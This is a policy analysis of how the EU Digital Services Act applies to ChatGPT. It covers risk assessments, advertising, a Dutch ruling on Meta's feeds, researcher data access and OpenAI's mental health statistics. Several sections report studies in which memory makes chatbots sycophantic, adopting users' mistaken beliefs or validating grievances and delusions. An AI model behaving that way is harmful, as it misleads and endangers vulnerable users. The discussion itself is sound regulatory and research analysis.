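By January 2027, OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment, take measures against the risks it finds, and be ready to meet the other duties of very large services, including having a compliance department and giving researchers access to data. The Commission supervises compliance in cooperation with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator.

The Commission has given only the first of the dates below. The others follow from the DSA and the audit regulation, assuming the duties start at the beginning of January.

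| Step | Latest date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties start and first risk assessment is due | January 2027 | Stated by the European Commission |
| Second risk assessment | About January 2028 | Derived: at least one a year |
| First audit report | About January 2028 | Derived: within a year of the start of the audit period |
| Publication of the first audit report | About April 2028 | Derived: within three months of OpenAI receiving it |

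If everyone uses the full time allowed, the public will see the first audit about 20 months after the designation and two and a half years after OpenAI reported 120.4 million users. The audit could be published sooner if the auditors finish early.

OpenAI will probably have to update its assessment between these dates, because it must assess critical new functions before launching them. Slaughter and May (2026) expect this to be more demanding for generative AI than for older services, since models change quickly and there is little guidance. Laureline Lemoine told Jahangir that new features might reach Europe later if companies do not plan for this. A delay of a few weeks could be worthwhile for a feature that remembers what a user has confided over years, but it would also hold back an update that made ChatGPT safer for suicidal users.

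OpenAI has said little in public about its plans. Its newest known statement is a help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026, again counting only "ChatGPT search". OpenAI does not say there whether it will assess conversations that do not involve a search, and no known later statement from the Commission settles the point.

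The help page also links to a form for reporting illegal content. The form would be of little use to a man whose sister has come to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that her neighbours are spying on her, because encouraging a delusion is rarely illegal. The DSA's requirements to assess and mitigate risks are more promising for such cases.

### Advertisements beside conversations

On 24 August 2026, a week before the designation, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European countries. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that the ads match the topic of the conversation and appear as "sponsored" cards below the answers, only for users of the free version and the low-cost Go subscription. According to Slaughter and May, OpenAI says the ads do not influence the answers.

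Advertising in ChatGPT raises a mental health concern because people may describe their problems to a chatbot in more detail than they would in a search box. A user who writes about her panic attacks might see an advertisement for an unproven supplement just below a sympathetic reply, and the reply might make her trust the advertisement more. Advertising also gives OpenAI, like social networks, a financial reason to keep people using its service. The risk assessment must cover the advertising system, so OpenAI should examine both problems.

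Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements that shows whether the advertiser aimed each one at particular groups of users and, if so, the main parameters used. ChatGPT advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations, topics or keywords for which their products may be relevant. If OpenAI published the hints, anyone could check whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about loneliness or insomnia.

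Olaizola Rosenblat thinks OpenAI may refuse to disclose the hints, arguing that they describe conversations and not groups of people. That distinction makes little difference when the topic is the user's own illness, because an advertiser that chooses conversations about living with depression will mostly reach people who are depressed. She wants the Commission to issue guidelines stating that OpenAI must disclose the hints. The guidelines would also have to specify whether the archive includes advertisements below answers that involved no search, since OpenAI could try to leave those out on the narrow reading.

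## Bits of Freedom v Meta: a feed without profiling, and a chatbot without memory

On a social network, the option without profiling that Article 38 requires is usually a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. ChatGPT has no feed, and its nearest equivalent is a conversation without memory. A Dutch lawsuit against Meta has tested what the duty means for feeds, and some of the same problems could arise with a chatbot's memory settings.

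### The Dutch case

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, wanted Meta to respect users' choice of a chronological feed on Instagram and Facebook. Meta refused, and talks failed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In September 2025 the group sued in the Amsterdam District Court, using a procedure for urgent cases because a national election was due on 29 October. Besides Article 38, it relied on two DSA articles about online platforms. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users choose and change their preferred feed directly and easily on the screen where the content appears. Article 25 bans dark patterns, designs that mislead users or wear them down.

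Instagram and Facebook already had non-profiled feeds, but they were often hard to find. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describes the court's findings screen by screen. The home pages of Instagram's iPhone app and website passed because users could switch feeds there directly. Instagram's Android home page and its Reels section failed because they hid the switch behind a logo or label, or showed it only after a swipe. Facebook users had to go through a menu to find chronological posts, and Facebook's Reels had no non-profiled version at all. The apps also went back to the profiled feed when someone moved to another section or reopened them.

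On 2 October 2025 the court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 and that switching users back was a dark pattern. It reasoned that a user who moves between sections has not decided to undo her earlier choice, and that having to choose "again and again" causes "choice fatigue" (quoted in Fabbri 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and the switch easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. It refused to order Meta to label feeds as "Profiled".

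Meta had asked the court to limit any order to the period before the election, and also said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would not have had to change anything. The appeal court later extended the deadline to 31 December, and Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs.

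The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, a tenth of what Bits of Freedom had asked for. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in these proceedings, although it planned to contest it in a full trial. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which is not known to have ruled. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could bring the old design back there too.

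Dutch users of Instagram and Facebook can now pick "Following" instead of "For you", and the apps remember the choice. Meta had largely complied with the orders by February, according to Bits of Freedom's *Finally, the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). The group then spent months using the apps to check whether Meta was following them, as it describes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026).

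Meta's auditor, EY, took a more favourable view than the court. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that EY inspected Facebook and concluded that the feed setting was "directly and easily accessible", and objects that such checks ignore how people experience the controls. EY may have looked at a different version of the app. But the court objected that the switch was not on the home page, which an auditor could have seen by opening the app.

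### How many people switch, and what changes

The Commission does not seem to know how many Europeans use non-profiled feeds. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to them. Bits of Freedom says it has received a great many messages from happy users, some of whom report spending less time online. It gives no numbers, and people who tried the new feed and disliked it had little reason to write.

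The best figure comes from a 2023 survey of active X users in the United States, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. X showed the two feeds as tabs, so an easily visible switch is not enough to persuade most people to leave the default, though many of them may prefer the algorithmic feed.

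The researchers then randomly assigned people to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one reduced a combined measure of engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Switching in the other direction increased it by a statistically significant 0.14 standard deviations. Neither switch significantly affected people's well-being.

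Other experiments found clearer effects on use. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms but saw more untrustworthy content. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week, they used TikTok less often and for less time, and their self-regulation improved, but they enjoyed the app less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so part of the change could have come from being observed for longer or from the novelty of the second feed.

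A non-profiled feed can therefore lead people to use a platform less, though they enjoy it somewhat less, but none of these experiments shows that it improves mental health. The X study measured average effects on adults, so it could easily have missed a benefit for the few users whose feeds had filled with videos about self-harm.

### Four layers of personalisation

A chatbot can adapt to its users in at least four ways, and they can't switch all of them off.

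| Layer | Is it profiling? | Can the user switch it off? | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Yes, in most uses | Yes | Continuity, including knowledge of an earlier crisis |
| Reference to past chats | Yes, in most uses | Yes | The same, and the detail of what both sides wrote |
| Current conversation | Disputed | Only by starting again | The ability to ask a follow-up question |
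| Model trained on user feedback | Probably not | No | Some of what makes the answers helpful |

Recording that a user is vegetarian hardly evaluates her, but recording that she is anxious and likes reassurance does, as does using that record to predict which answer will suit her. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that memory across sessions should count as profiling. In her view, OpenAI could satisfy Article 38 by letting users turn memory off and open a "temporary chat", which ChatGPT keeps out of its memory.

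Past chats can reveal things that the user never stated directly. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for about two weeks and then asked two models to guess the students' political views from the conversations. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models made these guesses because the researchers asked for them. An ordinary answer may not involve any such inference, but a user has no way to tell whether it does.

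The current conversation is the difficult case. Olaizola Rosenblat objects to her own proposal that a user may reveal their health, job, location and emotions in a single session, and the chatbot will use all of it. Read literally, the definition of profiling could cover a chatbot that infers grief from "I haven't slept since the funeral" and chooses gentler words. A chatbot could then avoid profiling only by forgetting each message before the next, and a grieving user would have to retell the whole story with every question.

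A search engine is a more workable comparison. Someone who types "signs of depression" reveals something about her health, but results that match those words are not profiled merely because they suit her. By the same reasoning, a temporary chat would not count as profiled. This reasoning is weaker when a session is very long. The students each had one continuous conversation, averaging 34,416 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a conversation of that length can contain far more about a person than a page of stored memories. A regulator could reasonably accept a chat as non-profiled if it really is temporary, and be more sceptical of one that a user can continue for months.

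The last layer is the model itself. It applies what it learned from users' ratings to everyone, so it does not evaluate the person it is talking to, and Article 38 probably does not cover it. But a problem in this layer can affect every conversation, as the GPT-4o update did, even if a user has turned memory off. OpenAI would have to address such a problem under Articles 34 and 35.

The Dutch ruling helps only partly in deciding how the switch should work. Making users open a new temporary chat every time they wanted to avoid memory would resemble Instagram's old arrangement. But the court based its demand for a lasting choice mainly on Articles 25 and 27, which apply to online platforms, not to search engines such as ChatGPT. It also cited the purpose of Article 38.

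Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta had removed essential functions from the non-profiled feeds. Neither court decided this point, because the group had not attached a claim to it. It remains unclear how much worse the law allows the non-profiled option to be, which would matter if OpenAI made other useful features depend on memory.

### Is a reply a recommendation?

Article 38 applies only to recommender systems. The DSA defines these as automated systems that suggest specific information to users, prioritise it or otherwise determine its "relative order or prominence", including after a search. ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well when it selects which web pages to read and cite. Systems that select advertisements fit it too. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal paper on online advertising, argues that very large services must therefore let users turn off ads based on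 profiling.

The definition is harder to apply to a reply that ChatGPT writes without searching. Any answer gives some information more prominence than the rest, and a chatbot that tells a grieving man about a support group before it mentions medication has put the two in order. But the definition seems to assume that the information exists before the system arranges it. If the chatbot tells him that his friends have let him down, it has written something new, which is hard to call a recommendation.

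Article 38 therefore probably covers ChatGPT's choice of sources and ads, but not most of the conversations in which mental health harm may arise. To demand a memory-free option for those conversations, the Commission would have to rely on Article 35 and would need evidence that memory increases the risk.

### What memory does to sycophancy

Jain and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a short profile that a model had distilled from them. The table shows how often the answers were sycophantic without context, and by how many percentage points each kind of context changed this.

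| Model | No context | With past conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The short profile made three of the five models much more agreeable than the full conversations did. One reason may be that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the researchers suspect mattered more than the facts about the user. Length may also matter, since long conversations unrelated to the user also made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro more agreeable.

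*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) found a more specific cause. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, let three commercial memory systems select what to store, and then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without context.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With the memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the rate was 1.1% with the full conversation and between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems.

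The memory systems tended to keep what the user had claimed and lose the assistant's correction. In one set of tests across the models, Mem0 led to the mistaken moral answer 42.1% of the time when the user had stood by the claim despite the assistant's objection, compared with 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Accurate memories helped about as much as inaccurate ones hurt, correcting 72% to 87% of the moral answers the models had originally got wrong. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy substantially by storing the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange.

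These results do not carry over directly to ChatGPT, which has its own memory system and newer models. Neither experiment tested how memory affects replies to users who are suicidal or delusional, so there is less evidence on safety than on sycophancy. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT that he was a real-life superhero. His case suggests that a long conversation can be dangerous, but it cannot show whether a shorter one would have been safer for him.

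### The same message, with and without memory

In a hypothetical case, a man has used a chatbot for a year. In spring he told it that he had taken an overdose after losing a job, and that his sister only pretends to care about him. The chatbot pointed out that she had driven him to hospital, but he did not respond. In autumn he writes, "They let me go today. Help me tell my sister not to come this weekend."

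With memory on, the chatbot may recognise that he has lost another job, that he attempted suicide after losing the last one, and that he is about to send away the one person who would be with him. It could ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and suggest that he let his sister come. But if the memory contains only his opinion of her, the kind of note that Bensal and colleagues found such systems keeping, the chatbot may agree that she is insincere and help him write a colder message than he would have written himself.

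A chatbot without memory can't validate grievances from earlier conversations. But it also can tell only that the man has had a bad day and wants to be alone. A good model might still ask how he is coping, since losing a job upsets most people. It has much less reason to ask about suicide, and he may not bring it up himself.

A better memory would keep the overdose and the sister's help, and record his complaint as something he said when he was upset. But the overdose is among the most sensitive facts a company could store about him. He may also have good reasons to want the chatbot to forget it, for instance if he has recovered and is tired of being offered a crisis line whenever he complains about work. That choice is his, though he may have made it on a calm day without thinking of a night like this one.

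OpenAI could test this trade-off before its first risk assessment by comparing replies to the same message with full, partial and no memory. The results would show how often the warning in the memory helps and how often the grievance does harm, which an imagined case cannot show.

### Defaults and opt-outs

Article 38 only requires a company to offer an option, so it can comply while nearly everyone stays on the default. Yet in a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted social media companies to stop profiling by default and 9% were opposed, according to People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*. The group campaigns against profiling and commissioned the poll. Agreeing with a proposal also takes less effort than changing a setting, and three quarters of the X users were on the default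 feed.

The people most at risk from chatbots may be the least likely to opt out of memory. Someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort probably values being remembered, and someone with a delusion may welcome a chatbot that recalls everything they have said in support of it. An opt-out is still worth offering, but it would mostly help people who are already wary of the chatbot.

Unlike autoplay and infinite scroll, which the Commission wants Meta to turn off by default, memory can alert a chatbot to a user's past overdose. The experiments also suggest that the effect of memory depends heavily on how a company builds it. The rate of sycophancy on moral questions was more than twice as high with Mem0 as with Zep, and GPT 5.1 became no more sycophantic with a memory profile. For adults, the Commission would have a stronger case under Article 35 for requiring OpenAI to test and correct the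 memory that most people use than for requiring it to switch that memory off. The opt-out should still be easy to find and should last until the user changes it.

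## The X fine: researcher access to platform data and to chatbot conversations

Outsiders can run their own tests of a chatbot's memory, but only OpenAI knows how ChatGPT's memory affects the people who use it every day. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to some of the data that very large services hold. The Commission has issued one fine for violating this right, against X, over data that was already public. Non-public data matters far more with chatbots, but the procedure for getting it is new and has worked poorly so far.

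### Two routes to data

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company under Article 40(12), and the company decides whether they qualify. For non-public data, a regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers" under Article 40(4) and then requests the data on their behalf. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

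The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets the rules for the vetted route. Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether ChatGPT's memory makes it more likely to go along with users' delusions. She would start with OpenAI's data catalogue, a public description of the data it holds. OpenAI must update the catalogue regularly, especially with data related to its risk assessments and audits. If OpenAI left delusions out of its risk assessment, the catalogue might also omit data about them, but she could still request that data.

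She would then file an application through the Commission's online portal. She must prove that she meets the conditions for vetted researchers, describe the data, and explain why she needs it and for how long. She must also set out the risks of handling the data and how she would prevent them. For personal data, she must give a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She can apply through the Dutch regulator, but it gives only an opinion, and the Irish regulator decides.

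If the Irish regulator agrees, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the method of access, and when access starts and ends. OpenAI might have to send her the data or place it in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where she can analyse the data under tight controls on copying. The system's operator must give each researcher an individual login, log all access and provide enough computing power for the project.

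OpenAI can then ask for changes to the request. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions, but not an automatic refusal. If OpenAI disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Irish regulator | 80 working days, longer in justified cases |
| Ask for changes to the request | OpenAI | 15 days |
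| Decide on the changes | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Propose mediation | OpenAI | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |

These limits add up to nearly eight months. If the psychologist applied in early January 2027 and OpenAI used every step, she could have her data around the end of August, well before the first audit of ChatGPT has to be public. OpenAI would also have to give her the documents she needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.

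### X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. According to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, €40 million of this was for failing to give researchers access to public data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a deficient advertising archive. X had interpreted too narrowly which researchers were eligible, reviewed their applications badly, limited how much data they could get and for how long, and prohibited them in its terms from collecting data themselves. X argued that the data was confidential, which Bekavac and Palmieri find implausible because X sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month.

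On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan. X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster screening and new terms that no longer forbid them to collect public data automatically from the site (scraping). It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The European Board for Digital Services had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

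The Commission has also preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of the duty to give researchers adequate access to public data, the German broadcaster DW reported. Meta denied any breach. TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. AliExpress avoided a finding on this point by making commitments. Researchers can also sue for access themselves, as Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) shows.

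Companies now approve a larger share of requests for public data than they did at first. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling report that TikTok's approval rate rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's from 33% to 61%. X has granted access less often. In a voluntary tracker described in WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, X had rejected 11 of 23 applications, while TikTok had approved 11 of 13.

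But approval does not guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri set up fake accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the apps showed those accounts, and then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts were unavailable, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The tools also left out most of the labels that show how a platform treats a post, including whether it ranks the post lower.

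A researcher who used such a tool to study self-harm videos would miss many of the worst ones. Chatbot data could be skewed in the same way if OpenAI supplied only the conversations that users had kept, since users may well delete conversations that frightened them.

### The first vetted requests

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, most of them about social media and some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a talk on 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that regulators had not approved any and called the companies' data catalogues superficial, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Regulators have not published how many applications they have refused.

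Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe the refusal of a data request they made with a colleague. They asked for TikTok data on how paid content promoted politicians during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they worked at universities, because their documents were in a language it does not accept. It also found that they had not shown enough about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, their need for the data or their publication plans.

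Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal procedure that needed the university's lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants should do better. Others will face a funding problem because, as Klinger and colleagues point out, applicants must document their funding, while funders often want proof of data access before they pay.

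The closest precedent for requesting data on AI-generated answers is a request about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the links in Google Search. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch says it wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. It sent the request to the German regulator in the week the new rules took effect. In February 2024, it had tried to request data about chatbots and the European elections, but the vetted route did not open for another 20 months.

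In early September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this research. That is hard to reconcile with Weller's statement, and AlgorithmWatch has reported only that it made the request.

The request is still a useful template because the data requested are counts, which reveal little about any individual. But it concerns the effect of generated answers on news sites, which clicks measure directly. There is no comparable count that would show whether a chatbot's reply made someone more afraid of her neighbours.

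### What a mental health researcher could request

A researcher could learn little about ChatGPT from public data. She could count the custom GPTs that are presented as therapists, or look at which advertisers target conversations about insomnia. But conversations are private unless users publish them, so she would need vetted-researcher access for almost everything else.

The delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users have seen, data used to personalise recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems and the results of A/B tests. These examples are clearly meant for platforms, but most have an equivalent in a chatbot. OpenAI might object that conversations without a web search fall outside its designation.

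The least intrusive request would be for the weekly share of EU users whose conversations OpenAI's systems flag for suicidal thoughts, delusions or emotional dependence, broken down by language, age group and model version. An auditor could ask for the same figures. They would show whether flags became more common after an update, or whether the systems flag far fewer conversations in Estonian than in English, but not why. If flags for delusions doubled in a week, the model might have become worse or OpenAI might have made its detector more sensitive, so researchers would also need the detector's error rates and the dates of any changes to it.

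The results of product experiments would be better evidence of cause. If OpenAI gave a new kind of memory to a random tenth of users, a researcher could compare how often its systems flagged conversations in the two groups, how long people talked and how many came back at night. A company may not have measured what matters most, such as whether users felt worse or saw less of their friends, and the researcher cannot make it do so, because Article 40 gives access only to existing data. These results would still be the most valuable data to request, since they contain few personal details and can separate a feature's effect from problems users already had.

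A record of changes to the model would help researchers use data from other sources. OpenAI did not announce the sycophantic update of April 2025 in advance, so nobody outside the company could have planned a study around it. Researchers could check whether calls to crisis lines or visits to emergency departments changed at the same time as later updates if they had the exact dates and the results of OpenAI's tests before and after each one. The effect of an update that was live for only a few days would be hard to detect in such figures, but the effect of one that was live for several months might be visible. OpenAI would probably resist this request the most, because the details could reveal trade secrets. The regulator could respond by requiring researchers to read them in a secure environment.

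Transcripts would let researchers see what the chatbot said in a flagged conversation, which a count cannot show. The chatbot might have referred the user to a crisis line ten times and then helped with a farewell letter, or it might have given a single clumsy reply that did no harm. In a long conversation, researchers could find the point at which the chatbot stopped questioning a delusion and started adding to it. They could also read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many crises the flagging systems miss. But transcripts end when the user stops typing, so they rarely show what happened to the person afterwards.

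### The privacy of conversations

Transcripts are also the most dangerous data to share. Removing names is not enough to protect users, because people describe their lives in detail. A nurse on a small island who writes about her divorce and her son's epilepsy would be recognisable to her neighbours. Users also write about relatives and colleagues who have never used the chatbot. If people learned that strangers might read their conversations, some might stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who have told nobody else that they are suicidal.

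The EU has had a similar problem with search data. The Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies, requires Google to share data on queries and clicks with rival search engines. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes how the Commission replaced a filter based on how often people enter a query with one based on the query's length and the entities it mentions. According to the article, the new filter is an improvement but leaves some vulnerabilities. Such filters would be of little use for long conversations, because no two people will write the same one.

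A company cannot refuse all access on privacy grounds, even to health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Under the delegated regulation, a company has a legal obligation to process the personal data needed to answer a reasoned request, and such processing counts as a substantial public interest that can justify using health data. TikTok's argument about the GDPR is therefore weaker against a vetted request than against one for public data. The researcher needs her own legal basis, and the Irish regulator can consult the data protection authorities before it decides. The regulator can also withdraw access if she breaks the conditions, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

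A secure environment makes it much harder for transcripts to leak, but a researcher could still recognise someone they know. The best protection is to have as few people as possible read the transcripts. Vetted researchers could run software like the MIT trial's classifiers inside the secure environment and export only totals. They would still need to read some conversations to check the software's results, but a few hundred might be enough, and OpenAI could remove names and places from those first.

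This protection makes research harder to verify. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that outside experts could not check findings based on data that nobody else may see. Another team could apply for the same data, but that might take most of a year.

Deleting conversations early would protect users even better, but it would leave researchers nothing to study. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) suggest that collecting less personal data may help reduce systemic risks. Olaizola Rosenblat describes a related difficulty with games, where much of the evidence of grooming and harassment is in live voice chat that companies don't store for long. If a chatbot company did not keep temporary chats, researchers could learn nothing from it about the people who chose them, perhaps to discuss something painful.

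On balance, privacy is a good reason to begin with counts and experiments and to release transcripts only for questions that require them. It doesn't justify withholding everything, because OpenAI already holds the conversations and analyses them for its own purposes. The regulator must also check that each request is necessary and proportionate, so it would probably refuse a researcher who asked for a million transcripts first.

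### Donated conversations and simulated users

Researchers can ask users for their conversations instead of going through OpenAI. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so users could obtain their ChatGPT history and donate it. Jain and colleagues did something similar with their students' conversations. Researchers can also ask donors about their mood and their friends, which they couldn't do with only OpenAI's logs.

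But donors choose to take part. Someone who believes his chatbot is a secret messenger may not trust a university with its messages, and a dead person's conversations can be donated only if the family has access to the account. Researchers therefore cannot use a sample of donors to estimate how common such cases are. Donated conversations also include things that other people told the donor in confidence. Klinger and colleagues think donations work best as a check on the data that companies supply.

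Simulated users raise no such privacy problem. Bensal and colleagues could give each memory system they tested the same conversation, which would be impossible with real people. Similar tests with suicidal or delusional characters would show how a chatbot behaves but not how its behaviour affects anyone, because a simulated user cannot become lonely. A script may also be a poor imitation of a person in crisis, who might make jokes, change the subject or write nothing for days.

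It is unclear whether Article 40(12) protects such tests. The Commission objected when X's terms stopped researchers from collecting public posts, but a chatbot writes its reply for one account, and no regulator or court is known to have decided whether that reply is "publicly accessible". Bekavac and Palmieri want the term to cover everything a platform recommends to its users, but even that definition would not clearly include a reply generated at a researcher's request.

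Combining simulated users with a vetted request may be the most informative approach. A team could hold several hundred scripted conversations with ChatGPT, some with clear signs of a suicidal crisis, and then ask OpenAI which ones its systems had flagged. This would show how many crises the systems miss and how many false alarms they raise, at least for scripted cases. The only private conversations involved would be the researchers' own.

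## OpenAI's figures on users in distress: what an auditor could check

On 27 October 2025, ten months before ChatGPT's designation, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and scores for how well its models respond to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common each problem is and compares the service before and after a change, which the risk reports of TikTok and Meta mostly don't do. An auditor judging a risk assessment of ChatGPT would probably start with figures like these and ask how OpenAI arrived at them.

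### The October 2025 figures

The estimates cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and what OpenAI calls "emotional reliance". This is nearly the same as emotional dependence, and OpenAI defines it as possible signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI measured the effect in real conversations, in clinicians' ratings of replies to difficult messages, and in automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. In the table, a reply is "non-compliant" if it does not fully meet OpenAI's written guides to good and bad behaviour.

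| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies in automated tests, old and new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

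ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The estimates therefore correspond to at least 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.2 million each with signs of suicidal planning or intent and of emotional reliance. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would count them more than once. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the numbers would have risen to at least 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million.

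OpenAI defines its two suicide figures differently. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If a woman writes that her family will soon have one less thing to worry about, her message might count toward the share of messages without her counting toward the share of users.

None of the three areas covers displacement. OpenAI left out depression itself because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form. A depressed man who puts off seeing a doctor, but never mentions suicide and isn't attached to the chatbot, would not appear in these figures.

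The improvements are also hard to interpret because OpenAI reports how much the rate of non-compliant replies fell in real use but not the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 40% to 14%. If each of the 1.2 million users with suicidal intent received one reply that mattered, 42,000 would get a non-compliant one in the first case and 168,000 in the second.

The clinicians' ratings are hard to reconcile with the automated scores. On emotional reliance, the new model failed 3% of the automated tests, and clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from it than from GPT-4o. If both methods measured the same thing, GPT-4o would have given an undesired reply about 5% of the time, far less often than the August version of GPT-5, which failed half of the automated tests. Perhaps the clinicians saw different conversations or were stricter than the automated grader. An auditor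 could find out by asking clinicians to rate a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

OpenAI recruited the clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

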